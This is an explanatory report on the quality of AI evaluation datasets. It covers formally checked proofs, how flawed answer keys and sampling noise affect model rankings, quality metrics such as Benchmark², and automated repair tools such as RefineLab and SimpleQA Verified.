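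In mathematics, a dataset can do without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody has to record the answer in advance, so the dataset can't contain a wrong one. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the four other AI systems tested solved none.

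Checking a proof is more reliable than checking an answer with a program written for one problem. Another Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, asks models for mathematical objects that software can test, such as a graph with certain properties. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from it because their checking programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". Between 10% and 40% of the benchmark's problems may have no solution of the required kind. A false conjecture stated in Lean is still a fair question, because a model can prove that it is false.

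With formal proofs, the main risk of error is in the question rather than the answer. Someone has to translate the conjecture into Lean, and if they make a mistake, a model could prove a different statement from the one the mathematician meant. Such translation is error-prone, as the many wrong formulas in FOLIO show. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the statements came from an existing public library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each of those against the original problem.

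The method also changes what the test measures. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on published results that are not yet in Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore think the scores they report may substantially underestimate models' mathematical ability.

Human referees can grade ordinary written proofs instead. In the second round of First Proof, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each submission. Referees can assess arguments that are hard to formalise, but they have to grade a new set of proofs for every new model. Neither kind of proof helps with most questions in biology, medicine or history, where a correct answer key still depends on finding a second person who knows the subject.

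## When do flaws change which model ranks higher?

Flaws in a dataset change which of two models ranks higher when they favour the weaker model by more than the stronger model's lead on the sound items. This can easily happen when the models are close and the dataset's error rate is high, but it is rare when the error rate is low. When the models are close, the ranking often depends more on which items happened to be included than on the flaws.

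### The gap between two models

Let ρ be the dataset's error rate. Let S be model A's lead over model B on the sound items, in percentage points, and F its lead on the flawed items. Then

observed gap = (1 − ρ)S + ρF.

Suppose model A scores 90% on the sound items and model B scores 88%, so S is 2. If both models fail every flawed item, F is 0. At an error rate of 6.5%, about the rate in MMLU, the observed gap is 1.87 points. At an error rate of 42%, the rate Epoch AI found in FrontierMath, the gap is 1.16 points. Both models score lower than they should and the gap shrinks, but A stays ahead.

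B can overtake A only if it does better on the flawed items, by more than S(1 − ρ)/ρ. For a true lead of 2 points, that means:

| Error rate | Dataset with about this rate | Lead B needs on the flawed items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | | 198 points (impossible) |
| 6.5% | MMLU | 29 points |
| 15% | Humanity's Last Exam, by its makers' estimate | 11 points |
| 30% | SWE-Bench Pro | 5 points |
| 42% | FrontierMath before its correction | Just under 3 points |

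If fewer than about 2% of a test's items are flawed, removing them can't reverse a 2-point lead, because two models' scores on those items can differ by at most 100 points. If 42% are flawed, removing them reverses the order when the leading model scored more than about 5 points higher than the other model on the flawed items.

Flaws can also create a gap between models that are equally good. Suppose two models do equally well on the sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where at least 16% of the tasks are flawed. If one model's pass rate on the flawed tasks is 30 percentage points higher because it has memorized the original solutions, it will lead by at least 4.8 points overall.

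### Random mistakes and one-sided ones

Wrong answer keys tend to favour the weaker model, but usually only slightly. On a four-option question with a wrong key, a model scores only by choosing the wrong option that the key lists. If a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, a model that is right 90% of the time will match a wrong key 3.3% of the time, and one that is right 88% of the time will match it 4% of the time. The weaker model's lead on these questions is therefore only a third of the stronger model's lead on questions with correct keys.

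With F equal to −S/3, the formula becomes

observed gap = S(1 − 4ρ/3).

Random mistakes of this kind would reverse the order only if more than 75% of the keys were wrong, or more than 50% on yes-or-no questions, where every wrong answer matches a wrong key.

A larger gap in the opposite direction needs a cause that affects one model more than the other. The grader may reject one model's way of writing answers. On the hardest quarter of Omni-MATH, for example, switching graders changed the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking by about 16 points. One model may also have trained on the incorrect answer keys. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones in two MMLU subjects, Professional Law and Formal Logic, and suggest that the models may have memorised the flawed questions. Another possible reason is that some flawed questions are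 unclear but still have the right answer in the key.

Humanity's Last Exam has a high error rate, and the HLE-Verified auditors' repairs changed which of two models ranked higher on the repaired questions. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 5.6 points on those questions before the repairs and trailed it by 2.3 points afterwards, so the flaws had favoured Claude. But they were only about a quarter of the text-only questions. Across all the text-only questions, Claude stayed ahead, though its lead narrowed from 5.6 points to 3.5.

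### How much of a gap is luck?

Even in a dataset with no flaws, a small gap between two models' scores may be due to chance. Suppose model A answers 156 of 198 questions correctly and model B answers 152, a gap of 2 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

The scores aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions and will mostly find the same ones hard. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking only at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. If A alone was right on b questions and B alone on c, the gap is (b − c)/n, and for small gaps its standard error is about

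√(b + c) / n.

Suppose A alone was right on 14 questions and B alone on 10. The standard error is √24 / 198, or 2.5 points, which is well below 4.2 but still larger than the 2-point gap. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would happen 54% of the time. With the same rate of disagreement, a 2-point gap would need a test of about 1,100 questions to be statistically significant.

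Flaws make this problem worse even when they favour neither model. If 42% of the 198 questions are flawed and both models fail all of those, only 115 questions are left to tell the models apart. Ambiguous questions can do more damage, because models that interpret them differently at random will disagree for reasons unrelated to which model is better.

A small gap can be inconclusive even on a large dataset. *From Small to Large*, the medical study discussed earlier, compared its best single model with a majority vote of twelve models on 3,076 questions. The single model scored 88.3% and the vote 88.0%. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.47, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur about 47% of the time.

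Few benchmark papers report such a test, as Bean and colleagues found, so readers usually can't tell which places on a leaderboard are secure.

### The new rankings in MMLU-Redux

MMLU-Redux, a relabelled sample of MMLU, provides the best-known evidence that flaws change rankings. In five subjects with many errors, Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models' scores on all questions with their scores on only the questions without errors. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. In Human Sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 0.91 to 0.43, and it dropped from fifth place to last.

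The change in Virology is much smaller than it sounds, because the first ranking includes at least 56 models and the second only ten. Among those ten, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first.

The ten models' scores on the unflawed Virology questions are too close together to rank the models. Of the 100 questions sampled, 57 were flawed, which left 43. The models scored from 0.86 to 0.93 on these, or 37 to 40 correct answers. If ten equally good models each had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of one another, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about six questions. The actual difference is only three, so the ranking on these 43 questions is almost no evidence of which model knows more virology.

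The two rankings also seem to use different sets of questions. Gema and colleagues took the scores for the first ranking, which covers all questions, from HELM, Stanford's leaderboard. In Virology, that ranking puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and GPT-4o third, although both have a score of 0.60. On a sample of 100 questions, two models with a score of 0.60 would be tied, so the HELM scores probably cover all 166 Virology questions in MMLU. The second ranking covers only the 43 sound questions in the sample. Some models could have changed places just because of which questions were in the sample.

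Removing flawed questions can't explain why GPT-4's score in Human Sexuality fell from 0.91 to 0.43. If 10 of 100 questions were flawed and GPT-4 had matched the answer key on all ten, removing them would lower its score only to 81 out of 90, or 0.90. For the score to fall to 0.43, at least 84% of the questions would have to be flawed, and Human Sexuality isn't among the subjects for which Gema and colleagues report more than 10% of questions to be flawed.

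Two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro have the opposite problem. Their scores in this subject rose from 0.37 to 0.94 and from 0.40 to 0.95, which flawed questions could explain only if about 60% of the questions were flawed. The most likely explanation for all three models is that the scores come from separate runs, one of which went wrong. For example, a content filter might have blocked questions about sex, or the software might have failed to read some of the answers.

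The new rankings therefore reflect changes in the questions, the number of models and probably the runs, as well as the effect of the errors. A fair test would keep each model's original answers, remove the flawed questions and recalculate the scores.

### Removing flawed questions from a medical test

*From Small to Large* compared twelve models on four sets of medical questions. A question can affect the order of two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. All twelve models got the same 1,448 of the 3,076 questions right (47.1%) and the same 107 wrong (3.5%), so the ranking depended entirely on the other 1,521 questions, about half the total.

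The auditing model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the answer keys for three groups of questions:

| Group | Questions checked | Flawed | Key wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) | 6 |
| All twelve models were wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) | 19 |
| All twelve models were right | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the other flawed questions were ambiguous or had a second answer as defensible as the one in the key. A much larger share of the questions that every model missed were flawed, but those questions lower every score equally, so they can't change the order. Only the 60 flawed questions in the first group can affect the order of the leading models.

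Removing all 125 flawed questions left Qwen 3.7 Plus in first place and the other models in the same order, except that it broke a tie between two DeepSeek models. The removal could have changed the ranking. Qwen led GPT-5.6 Luna by 14 questions, so Qwen would have lost first place if it had been marked correct on at least 15 more of the flawed questions than Luna.

DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro both scored 86.83% with the flawed questions included. Without them, V4 Flash scored 89.87% and V4 Pro 89.56%, a difference of about nine questions. The two models disagreed on more than 100 of the remaining questions, so the standard error of the difference is at least ten questions. V4 Flash's lead is smaller than that, so it doesn't show that V4 Flash is the better model.

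The result gives some reason to trust the top of this ranking, though it depends on a model's judgement of the answer keys. The audit also skipped most of the questions on which the top four models agreed but weaker models didn't, so it provides less evidence about the order of lower-ranked models.

The format of the questions mattered more than the flaws. When the models had to write an answer without seeing the options, their average score on three of the benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, fell from fifth to eighth, and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh. Both rankings are valid, because recognising a correct answer and producing one are different abilities.

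### Claims of near-perfect reliability

A dataset with a moderate error rate can often rank models correctly, but it can't show that a model almost never fails. Suppose one model fails 1% of sound questions and another fails 0.1%, a tenfold difference that would matter a great deal to a bank or a hospital. If 5% of the dataset's questions are flawed and both models fail all of those, they will score about 94.1% and 94.9%. Both would appear to fail about one question in twenty.

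Researchers often stop using a dataset at this point because they assume the models' remaining mistakes come from errors in the dataset. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption on samples from fifteen older benchmarks. The researchers ran several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys, removed badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

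The table compares the average number of mistakes per model before and after this cleaning for four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300, 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 300, 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250, 164 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
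| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200, 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Flaws in the dataset caused most of the apparent mistakes on SVAMP and SQuAD2.0, about half on GSM8K, and only a tenth on Winograd. The assumption that such flaws explain models' apparent mistakes was therefore partly right, but none of the 24 models tested got a perfect score on the cleaned GSM8K questions. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

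The cleaning also made it possible to find patterns in the real mistakes, which are easy to miss when half of the apparent mistakes are false alarms. One problem asks how many six-seat buses are needed for 4,422 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then said that it had to round up because there can't be a fraction of a bus, and answered 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

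The platinum benchmarks may still contain errors, because nobody inspected the questions on which every model's answer matched the key. Human checkers can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels for 100 mathematics questions with those in MMLU-Redux and found one disagreement, where an MMLU-Redux expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

A perfect score on a clean dataset also shows that a model is reliable only if the dataset has enough questions. If a model answers all n questions correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n. For the 274 GSM8K questions, that is 1.1%. A model would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a mistake to show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time, and three flawed questions among them could make a perfect model appear to fail at that rate.

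*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, also tests reliability on easy questions. Its 544 prompts form families of four closely related questions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Under the strictest score, a model passes a family only if it consistently answers correctly across the related prompts and repeated runs.

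This requirement separates models whose ordinary scores are almost equal. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the difference between first and fifth place is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring places may not be.

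The strict score is very sensitive to flaws, because one bad prompt can make a model fail a whole family. If five of the 544 prompts were flawed, each in a different family, a perfect model could fail 3.7% of the families. The leading model failed 7.6%, so those five prompts could explain almost half of its failures.

Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts. Like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, this makes it easier for a question with a wrong answer key to get in. But the questions also had to be simple enough for people to solve without special knowledge, so their answers are much easier to check.

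The top five models also scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough to pass a family. This suggests that few families have plainly wrong reference answers. Ambiguous prompts would be harder to detect, because a model might interpret one correctly in one run but not in the next, which would look like unreliability. Outsiders can check only about a fifth of the prompts, because Google keeps the rest private.

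### The debate over rankings

Even before today's language models, researchers were concerned that errors in datasets could change rankings. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. They found that ResNet-18, a small image classifier, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled images increased by 6%.

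The reversal in this study was hypothetical, though the result is often cited as proof that label errors reverse rankings. ResNet-50 was still ahead of the smaller model at ImageNet's actual error rate. The smaller model did better on the mislabelled images, so it could have ranked first on a dataset with more of them.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has argued that rankings are much more dependable than scores. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories, although their accuracy differs. His group also built ImageNot, a dataset with as many images and categories as ImageNet but with labels taken from noisy web captions. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that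 when the group trained the main ImageNet-era models on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

*Don't Label Twice*, also from Hardt's group, considers how to use a limited labeling budget to find out which of two classifiers is better at a yes-or-no task. It proves that collecting one noisy label for each of many items is better than collecting several labels for each of fewer items.

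Suppose the budget is 1,000 labels and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. With one label per item, the observed gap between the two classifiers is 80% of the true gap. With three labels per item and a majority vote, only 2.8% of the final labels are wrong and the observed gap is 94% of the true one, but there are only 333 items. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so we can compare the two datasets by multiplying the fraction of the gap that remains by that square root. The result is 25 for single labels and 17 for triple labels, so the larger, noisier dataset is better for comparing the classifiers.

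The theorem can fail if errors systematically favour the worse classifier or if new items are expensive even before labelling. *Don't Label Twice* describes these cases as unusual, but both can occur in language model benchmarks. Graders and answer keys that models have memorised can favour particular models, and writing a new research-level mathematics problem costs hundreds of dollars. Paying a second person to check an existing problem may then be a better use of money than writing another one.

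Hardt doesn't claim that language model rankings are as stable as the ImageNet rankings were. One reason is that models have trained on different and mostly unknown data, so a worse model may score higher because it trained on more data relevant to the test. He suggests fine-tuning all models on the same practice data before comparing them. Another reason is that many benchmarks now combine several tasks, and adding weak models to these benchmarks can change the order of the top models.

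When a leaderboard averages each model's place on several tasks, adding weak models can change which of two stronger models ranks higher. Suppose A beats B on two of three tasks, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weak models then join, placing between B and A on the third task and below both on the other two. A's average place drops to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), Hardt considers current benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

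Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, which discusses the *Fantastic Bugs* study, warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weaker models and penalise better ones, and that developers may then put money into the wrong model or hold back a good one. Flaws can change the ranking when many of them favour one model or when the models' scores are close. But the medical study suggests that flaws don't always change the order, even when there are enough of them to do so.

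Both sides can be right because they are partly talking about different uses of a benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* compares these uses to a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and a certificate, which has to confirm that a model has reached a certain level. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs only the correct order, so errors that affect both versions equally do little harm. A hospital that requires 99% accuracy needs the score itself to be right, so a test with a 5% error rate is useless to the hospital even if it ranks every model correctly. The AIMS Lab adds that anyone who relies on the order also needs evidence that it is correct.

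## Can software measure and repair dataset quality?

Software can measure how well a dataset separates models and edit the items to match targets for topics and difficulty. Both are practical for thousands of items. But metrics based on models' scores can't reliably detect wrong answer keys, and there is little evidence so far that automatic repairs make model rankings more accurate.

### The three scores in Benchmark²

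Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, rated 15 benchmarks using the results of 11 models from four families, such as Llama 3.1 in two sizes. They calculated three scores for each benchmark:

- Ranking consistency is how closely the benchmark's ranking of the models agrees with the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field. It is the average of Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.
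- Discriminability is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2 percentage points.
- Capability alignment depends on how often a smaller model gets a question right when a larger model from the same family gets it wrong. If this happens in a share v of comparisons, the score is exp(−12v), so 1 means that it never happens.

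The overall quality score is a weighted average:

quality = 0.3 × (consistency + 1)/2 + 0.3 × discriminability + 0.4 × alignment.

The results for five of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ARC | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
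| SIQA | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics contest, ranked first of the 15 benchmarks, partly because of how the formulas work. The discriminability formula divides by the models' mean score, which favours hard benchmarks. Three models that score 10%, 20% and 30% give a discriminability of 0.41, while three that score 70%, 80% and 90% give 0.10, although the gaps are the same. The formula also counts a difference of a single AIME problem as meaningful, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. The Llama family got a perfect alignment score on AIME, but its smaller model solved none of the problems, so it could not have beaten the larger one.

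SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, had the lowest alignment score in all four families. Its score of 0.23 means that the smaller model beat the larger one in about 12% of comparisons. Bad questions or guessing could cause this. If two models guess on four-option questions, the smaller one will be right and the larger one wrong 19% of the time. SIQA's rating also depends on the number 12 in the formula, which Qian and colleagues chose to spread the scores out. With 6 instead, SIQA would score 0.48 and move from "significant quality issues" to "acceptable" on their scale.

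Qian and colleagues also used discriminability and alignment to select about 35% of the questions. The shorter tests ranked the models much as the full ones did, with a τ of 0.93. Random selection did nearly as well, at 0.91 ± 0.04. The selected questions gave more stable rankings when the researchers repeatedly drew new samples (0.69 against 0.59), which is partly expected because they had picked questions on which larger models beat smaller ones. Three models that played no part in the selection moved an average of one place.

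### Hardness, separability and diversity

In 2025, *The Measure of All Measures* proposed three different metrics: how hard a benchmark is, how cleanly it separates models, and how diverse its topics and languages are. Developers could use them to choose between benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Diversity is a useful addition because a benchmark with very narrow coverage can still score well on all three Benchmark² metrics. The paper also proposed a leaderboard index that gives models more credit for solving hard items.

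Other projects combine similar measures. The *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives roughly equal weight to discrimination, room for improvement among the best models, and impact (how widely people use the benchmark). *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, selects items from a large pool for their difficulty, separability, diversity and novelty. Its developers say a good benchmark must be valid, but their quality score combines only discrimination and stability. *GuessBench* (2025), a test for models that interpret images, presents its high difficulty and separability as measures of dataset quality.

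### What the metrics miss when answer keys are wrong

None of the metrics in Benchmark² or *The Measure of All Measures* checks whether answer keys are correct, and wrong keys can even improve a benchmark's results on these metrics. If 20% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and no model matches them, every model's score falls by a fifth and the ranking stays the same. The standard deviation and mean of the scores also fall by a fifth, so discriminability barely changes.

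The alignment score goes up, because a smaller model can't beat a larger one on an item that both fail. If smaller models win 5% of comparisons on the sound items, they win only 4% across the whole benchmark. Alignment rises from 0.55 to 0.62, above the minimum of 0.6 that Qian and colleagues recommend. The benchmark also looks harder, since a best score of 90% falls to 72%.

The effect depends on which models match the wrong keys:

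| Metric | No model matches them | Mostly weaker models match them | Mostly stronger models match them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking consistency | Same | Same or lower | Same |
| Discriminability | About the same | Lower | Higher |
| Capability alignment | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Best model's error rate | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| Topic diversity | Same | Same | Same |

Weaker models might match a wrong key because it repeats a common misconception. Alignment then falls, as it should. Land and Bikel's search for wrong keys relies on a similar pattern. Stronger models might instead match wrong keys they have memorised, which makes the benchmark look better than it would with correct keys.

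An index that gives extra credit for hard items could make the problem of wrong answer keys worse. If it measures difficulty by how many models fail an item, items with wrong keys will be among the hardest, and a model that happens to match a wrong key will gain more than it would from answering a sound item correctly.

### How RefineLab edits a dataset

RefineLab, the repair software from Luo and colleagues, changes the items themselves. It works in five steps:

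1. The user sets a target share for each topic and difficulty level. The default is no easy items, 40% medium and 60% hard.
2. The software tries each kind of edit on small batches of items to estimate how much it helps and how many tokens it uses.
3. An optimiser chooses the edits with the largest total estimated gain that fit within a token budget.
4. A language model, GPT-4o by default, makes the edits. It compares new items with others whose difficulty is already rated, using Elo ratings, and keeps only those at the intended level.
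5. A validator checks the answers and tries to correct mistakes.

RefineLab can make five kinds of edit. It can remove an item because its topic is too common, remove one because its difficulty level is too common, write a new item on a rare topic, rewrite an item at a different difficulty, or replace the wrong options in a multiple-choice question with ones that reflect typical mistakes. Replacing the wrong options usually takes less work than writing a new question.

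For mathematics, the validator has the model write a Python program that solves the problem. For factual questions, it retrieves Wikipedia passages and has the model identify which answer they support. If the passages don't settle the question, the prompt instructs the model to rely on its own knowledge, which may include misconceptions. The prompts also include the existing answer, which may make the model less likely to detect a mistake.

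### Choosing edits within a budget

The optimiser solves an integer programme, a problem in which each decision is yes or no. Let xᵢₖ be 1 if the software applies edit k to item i, and 0 if it doesn't. Let Δᵢₖ be the estimated gain, cᵢₖ the cost and B the budget. The software tries to

maximise Σ xᵢₖΔᵢₖ, subject to Σ xᵢₖcᵢₖ ≤ B.

Suppose there are three items, two possible edits and a budget of 1,000 tokens:

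| Item | Gain from new wrong options (400 tokens) | Gain from a new question (500 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

The best plan is to write new questions from items 1 and 2, which uses the whole budget for a gain of 14. New wrong options for item 1 have the highest gain per token, but choosing them leaves enough tokens for only one new question, for a total gain of 13.

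Finding an exact solution can take too long when there are thousands of items, so Luo and colleagues solve an easier version that allows fractions of an edit, and then round the result. In this example, the solution to the easier version includes the new options for item 1, one new question and a fifth of another. Dropping the fraction leaves a gain of 13.

When the budget is the only limit, solving the easier version always amounts to picking the edits with the highest gain per token. Luo and colleagues describe their "greedy" comparison method in the same way, so the two methods should choose almost the same edits. But with half the full budget, RefineLab reduced the divergence from the topic target to 0.063, while the greedy method reduced it only to 0.190. The formula can't explain this difference, so RefineLab's advantage probably comes from something else in the software, such as how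 it chooses between edits with equal estimates.

A second problem is that the formula adds up the gains even when they overlap. Suppose both new questions in the example would be on organic chemistry, but the dataset needs only one more on that topic. The second question would add nothing, so the "best" plan would gain only 7, while the plan with one new question would still gain 13.

### RefineLab's results on five datasets

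Luo and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence from their targets before and after refinement, where 0 is a perfect match. They also had people check 400 items from each refined dataset:

| Dataset | Topic divergence | Difficulty divergence | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.046 → 0.001 | 0.142 → 0.005 | 2.3% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.124 → 0.010 | 0.143 → 0.042 | 1.2% |
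| GSM8K | 0.112 → 0.005 | 0.133 → 0.005 | 3.0% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.300 → 0.012 | 0.320 → 0.090 | 1.0% |
| HumanEval | 0.280 → 0.002 | 0.131 → 0.021 | 1.8% |

The software met its topic targets very closely, and did so again with three different chemistry curricula on MMLU's College Chemistry questions. It cost up to about $0.03 per item, or roughly $420 for all of MMLU's test questions.

The difficulty results are less informative, because the software chooses which items to keep based on a model's estimates of their difficulty. In tests on medical exams, such estimates matched real difficulty only moderately well. Models did score lower on the refined items, so many of those items were probably harder.

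The error rates are low, but without rates for the original datasets, they don't show how much RefineLab improved the data. Gema and colleagues estimated an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU, which suggests a real improvement, but they used different reviewers and a different definition of a flaw. Luo and colleagues also say their rates cover only refined samples, which may leave out items the software never changed.

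Three PhD students judged each item as correct, flawed or uncertain, and the analysis excluded the uncertain ones, which could also lower the error rates. If they had marked 20 of the 400 MMLU items as uncertain and half of those were flawed, the true error rate would be almost 5%, about twice the reported rate. The comparison would be much better if the same reviewers checked a mix of original and refined items without knowing which was which.

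RefineLab also reports that it corrected 90% to 95% of the errors its validator had flagged, depending on the dataset. This doesn't show how many errors the validator missed.

Models can plausibly write questions with low error rates. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), models wrote 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Automatic checks removed 11% of them. The share of faulty questions depended heavily on the model, ranging from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen3 model. Two people then reviewed 146 of the questions, and at least one reviewer found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). They agreed on only one of those five, so this rate is uncertain.

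### Does a wider spread mean a better test?

After refinement, the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models grew from 2.2 to 11.8 percentage points on GSM8K and from 0.6 to 13.4 on HumanEval. Luo and colleagues treat this as evidence that the refined datasets better reveal differences in ability.

A wider spread of scores was to be expected because the target had no easy items, on which strong models' scores differ little. The wider spread makes the test more useful for comparing strong models, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is more accurate.

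The refined GSM8K also tests somewhat different skills. Geometry was rare in the original, and RefineLab added hard geometry problems. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on geometry fell by more than 60%. The drop might reflect a real weakness in the model, but some of the new problems could also be flawed. Luo and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for the new problems.

GPT-4o was both the default editor and one of the seven models tested, so it may have had an advantage. Zheng and colleagues found that such advantages were usually small. On their English computer science questions, most model families did slightly better on questions written by their own family, but Claude did 9 points worse on its own, possibly because it wrote harder questions. It is therefore hard to predict whether any bias in RefineLab would help or hurt GPT-4o.

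Luo and colleagues also claim that refinement makes rankings more consistent. When they tested the models on GSM8K with six prompting methods, refinement reduced the average range of a model's scores from 8.4 to 4.9 points. The scores became more stable, but the researchers didn't count how often models changed places. The order probably became more stable too, since the range is now much smaller than the gap between the first and fifth models, but that doesn't show the order is correct.

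In the appendix, Luo and colleagues test two other difficulty targets on 1,000 GSM8K problems. One has equal shares of easy, medium and hard items, and the other has 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard. RefineLab came close to both targets, but they report no model scores for either version. Those scores would help show how much of the wider spread came from removing the easy items.

### Checking a repaired ranking against other tests

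A repaired benchmark is more convincing if its ranking of models agrees better with other tests of the same ability. Sun and colleagues checked for this agreement in eight mathematics benchmarks. They made the spread of difficulty in each benchmark more even, only by removing items, and then compared its ranking of models with the ranking from the average scores on the other seven.

The average correlation between each benchmark's ranking and those of the other seven rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895, so the improvement came from the choice of items. But about 60% of the increase came from a single benchmark, Minerva-Math, which rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight didn't change. The other seven benchmarks may also share some of a benchmark's flaws, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a ranking is right.

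Sun and colleagues also developed BenchFill, which writes new items to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. A language model rewrites existing items, and GPT-5.4 checks the new answers. A panel of models then tries each item up to 32 times, and their results determine its difficulty. At least three experts reviewed each of the 24 items in the final selection, and they accepted all of them. With so few items, the true share of flawed ones could be as high as about 12%.

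To test whether the new items help, the researchers trained three models to improve at a level of difficulty that an AIME test didn't cover. The improvement didn't show up on the original 30 problems for any of the models, but it did for all three when one BenchFill item was added. Nearly all of the detected gain came from the added item, on which the models' success rates rose by roughly 70 to 100 percentage points. One item can't show whether a model has improved at a whole level of difficulty or has just learned to solve that kind of problem.

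### SimpleQA Verified

People can also rebuild a dataset by hand, using software to help find problems. OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It was meant to be diverse, but 119 of the questions are about when towns in Colombia were founded, and roughly a third of the answers are dates.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the dataset to 1,000 questions and changed its topic balance, difficulty and answer keys. The table shows how each stage affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions it answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions it answered correctly.

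| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Remove questions with shared sources or similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
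| Remove questions that three leading models all solved | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Fixing the questions and answers raised the score by 4.4 points, and removing easy questions then lowered it by 2.8, so the final score is almost the same as the original. Someone who compared only those two scores might conclude that the errors hadn't mattered.

Some of the fixes changed the grading. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the answer is 8,282. The old grader rejected 8,333, but the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Haas and colleagues also told the grader to ignore extra information in a response and to give no credit for listing several answers without choosing one.

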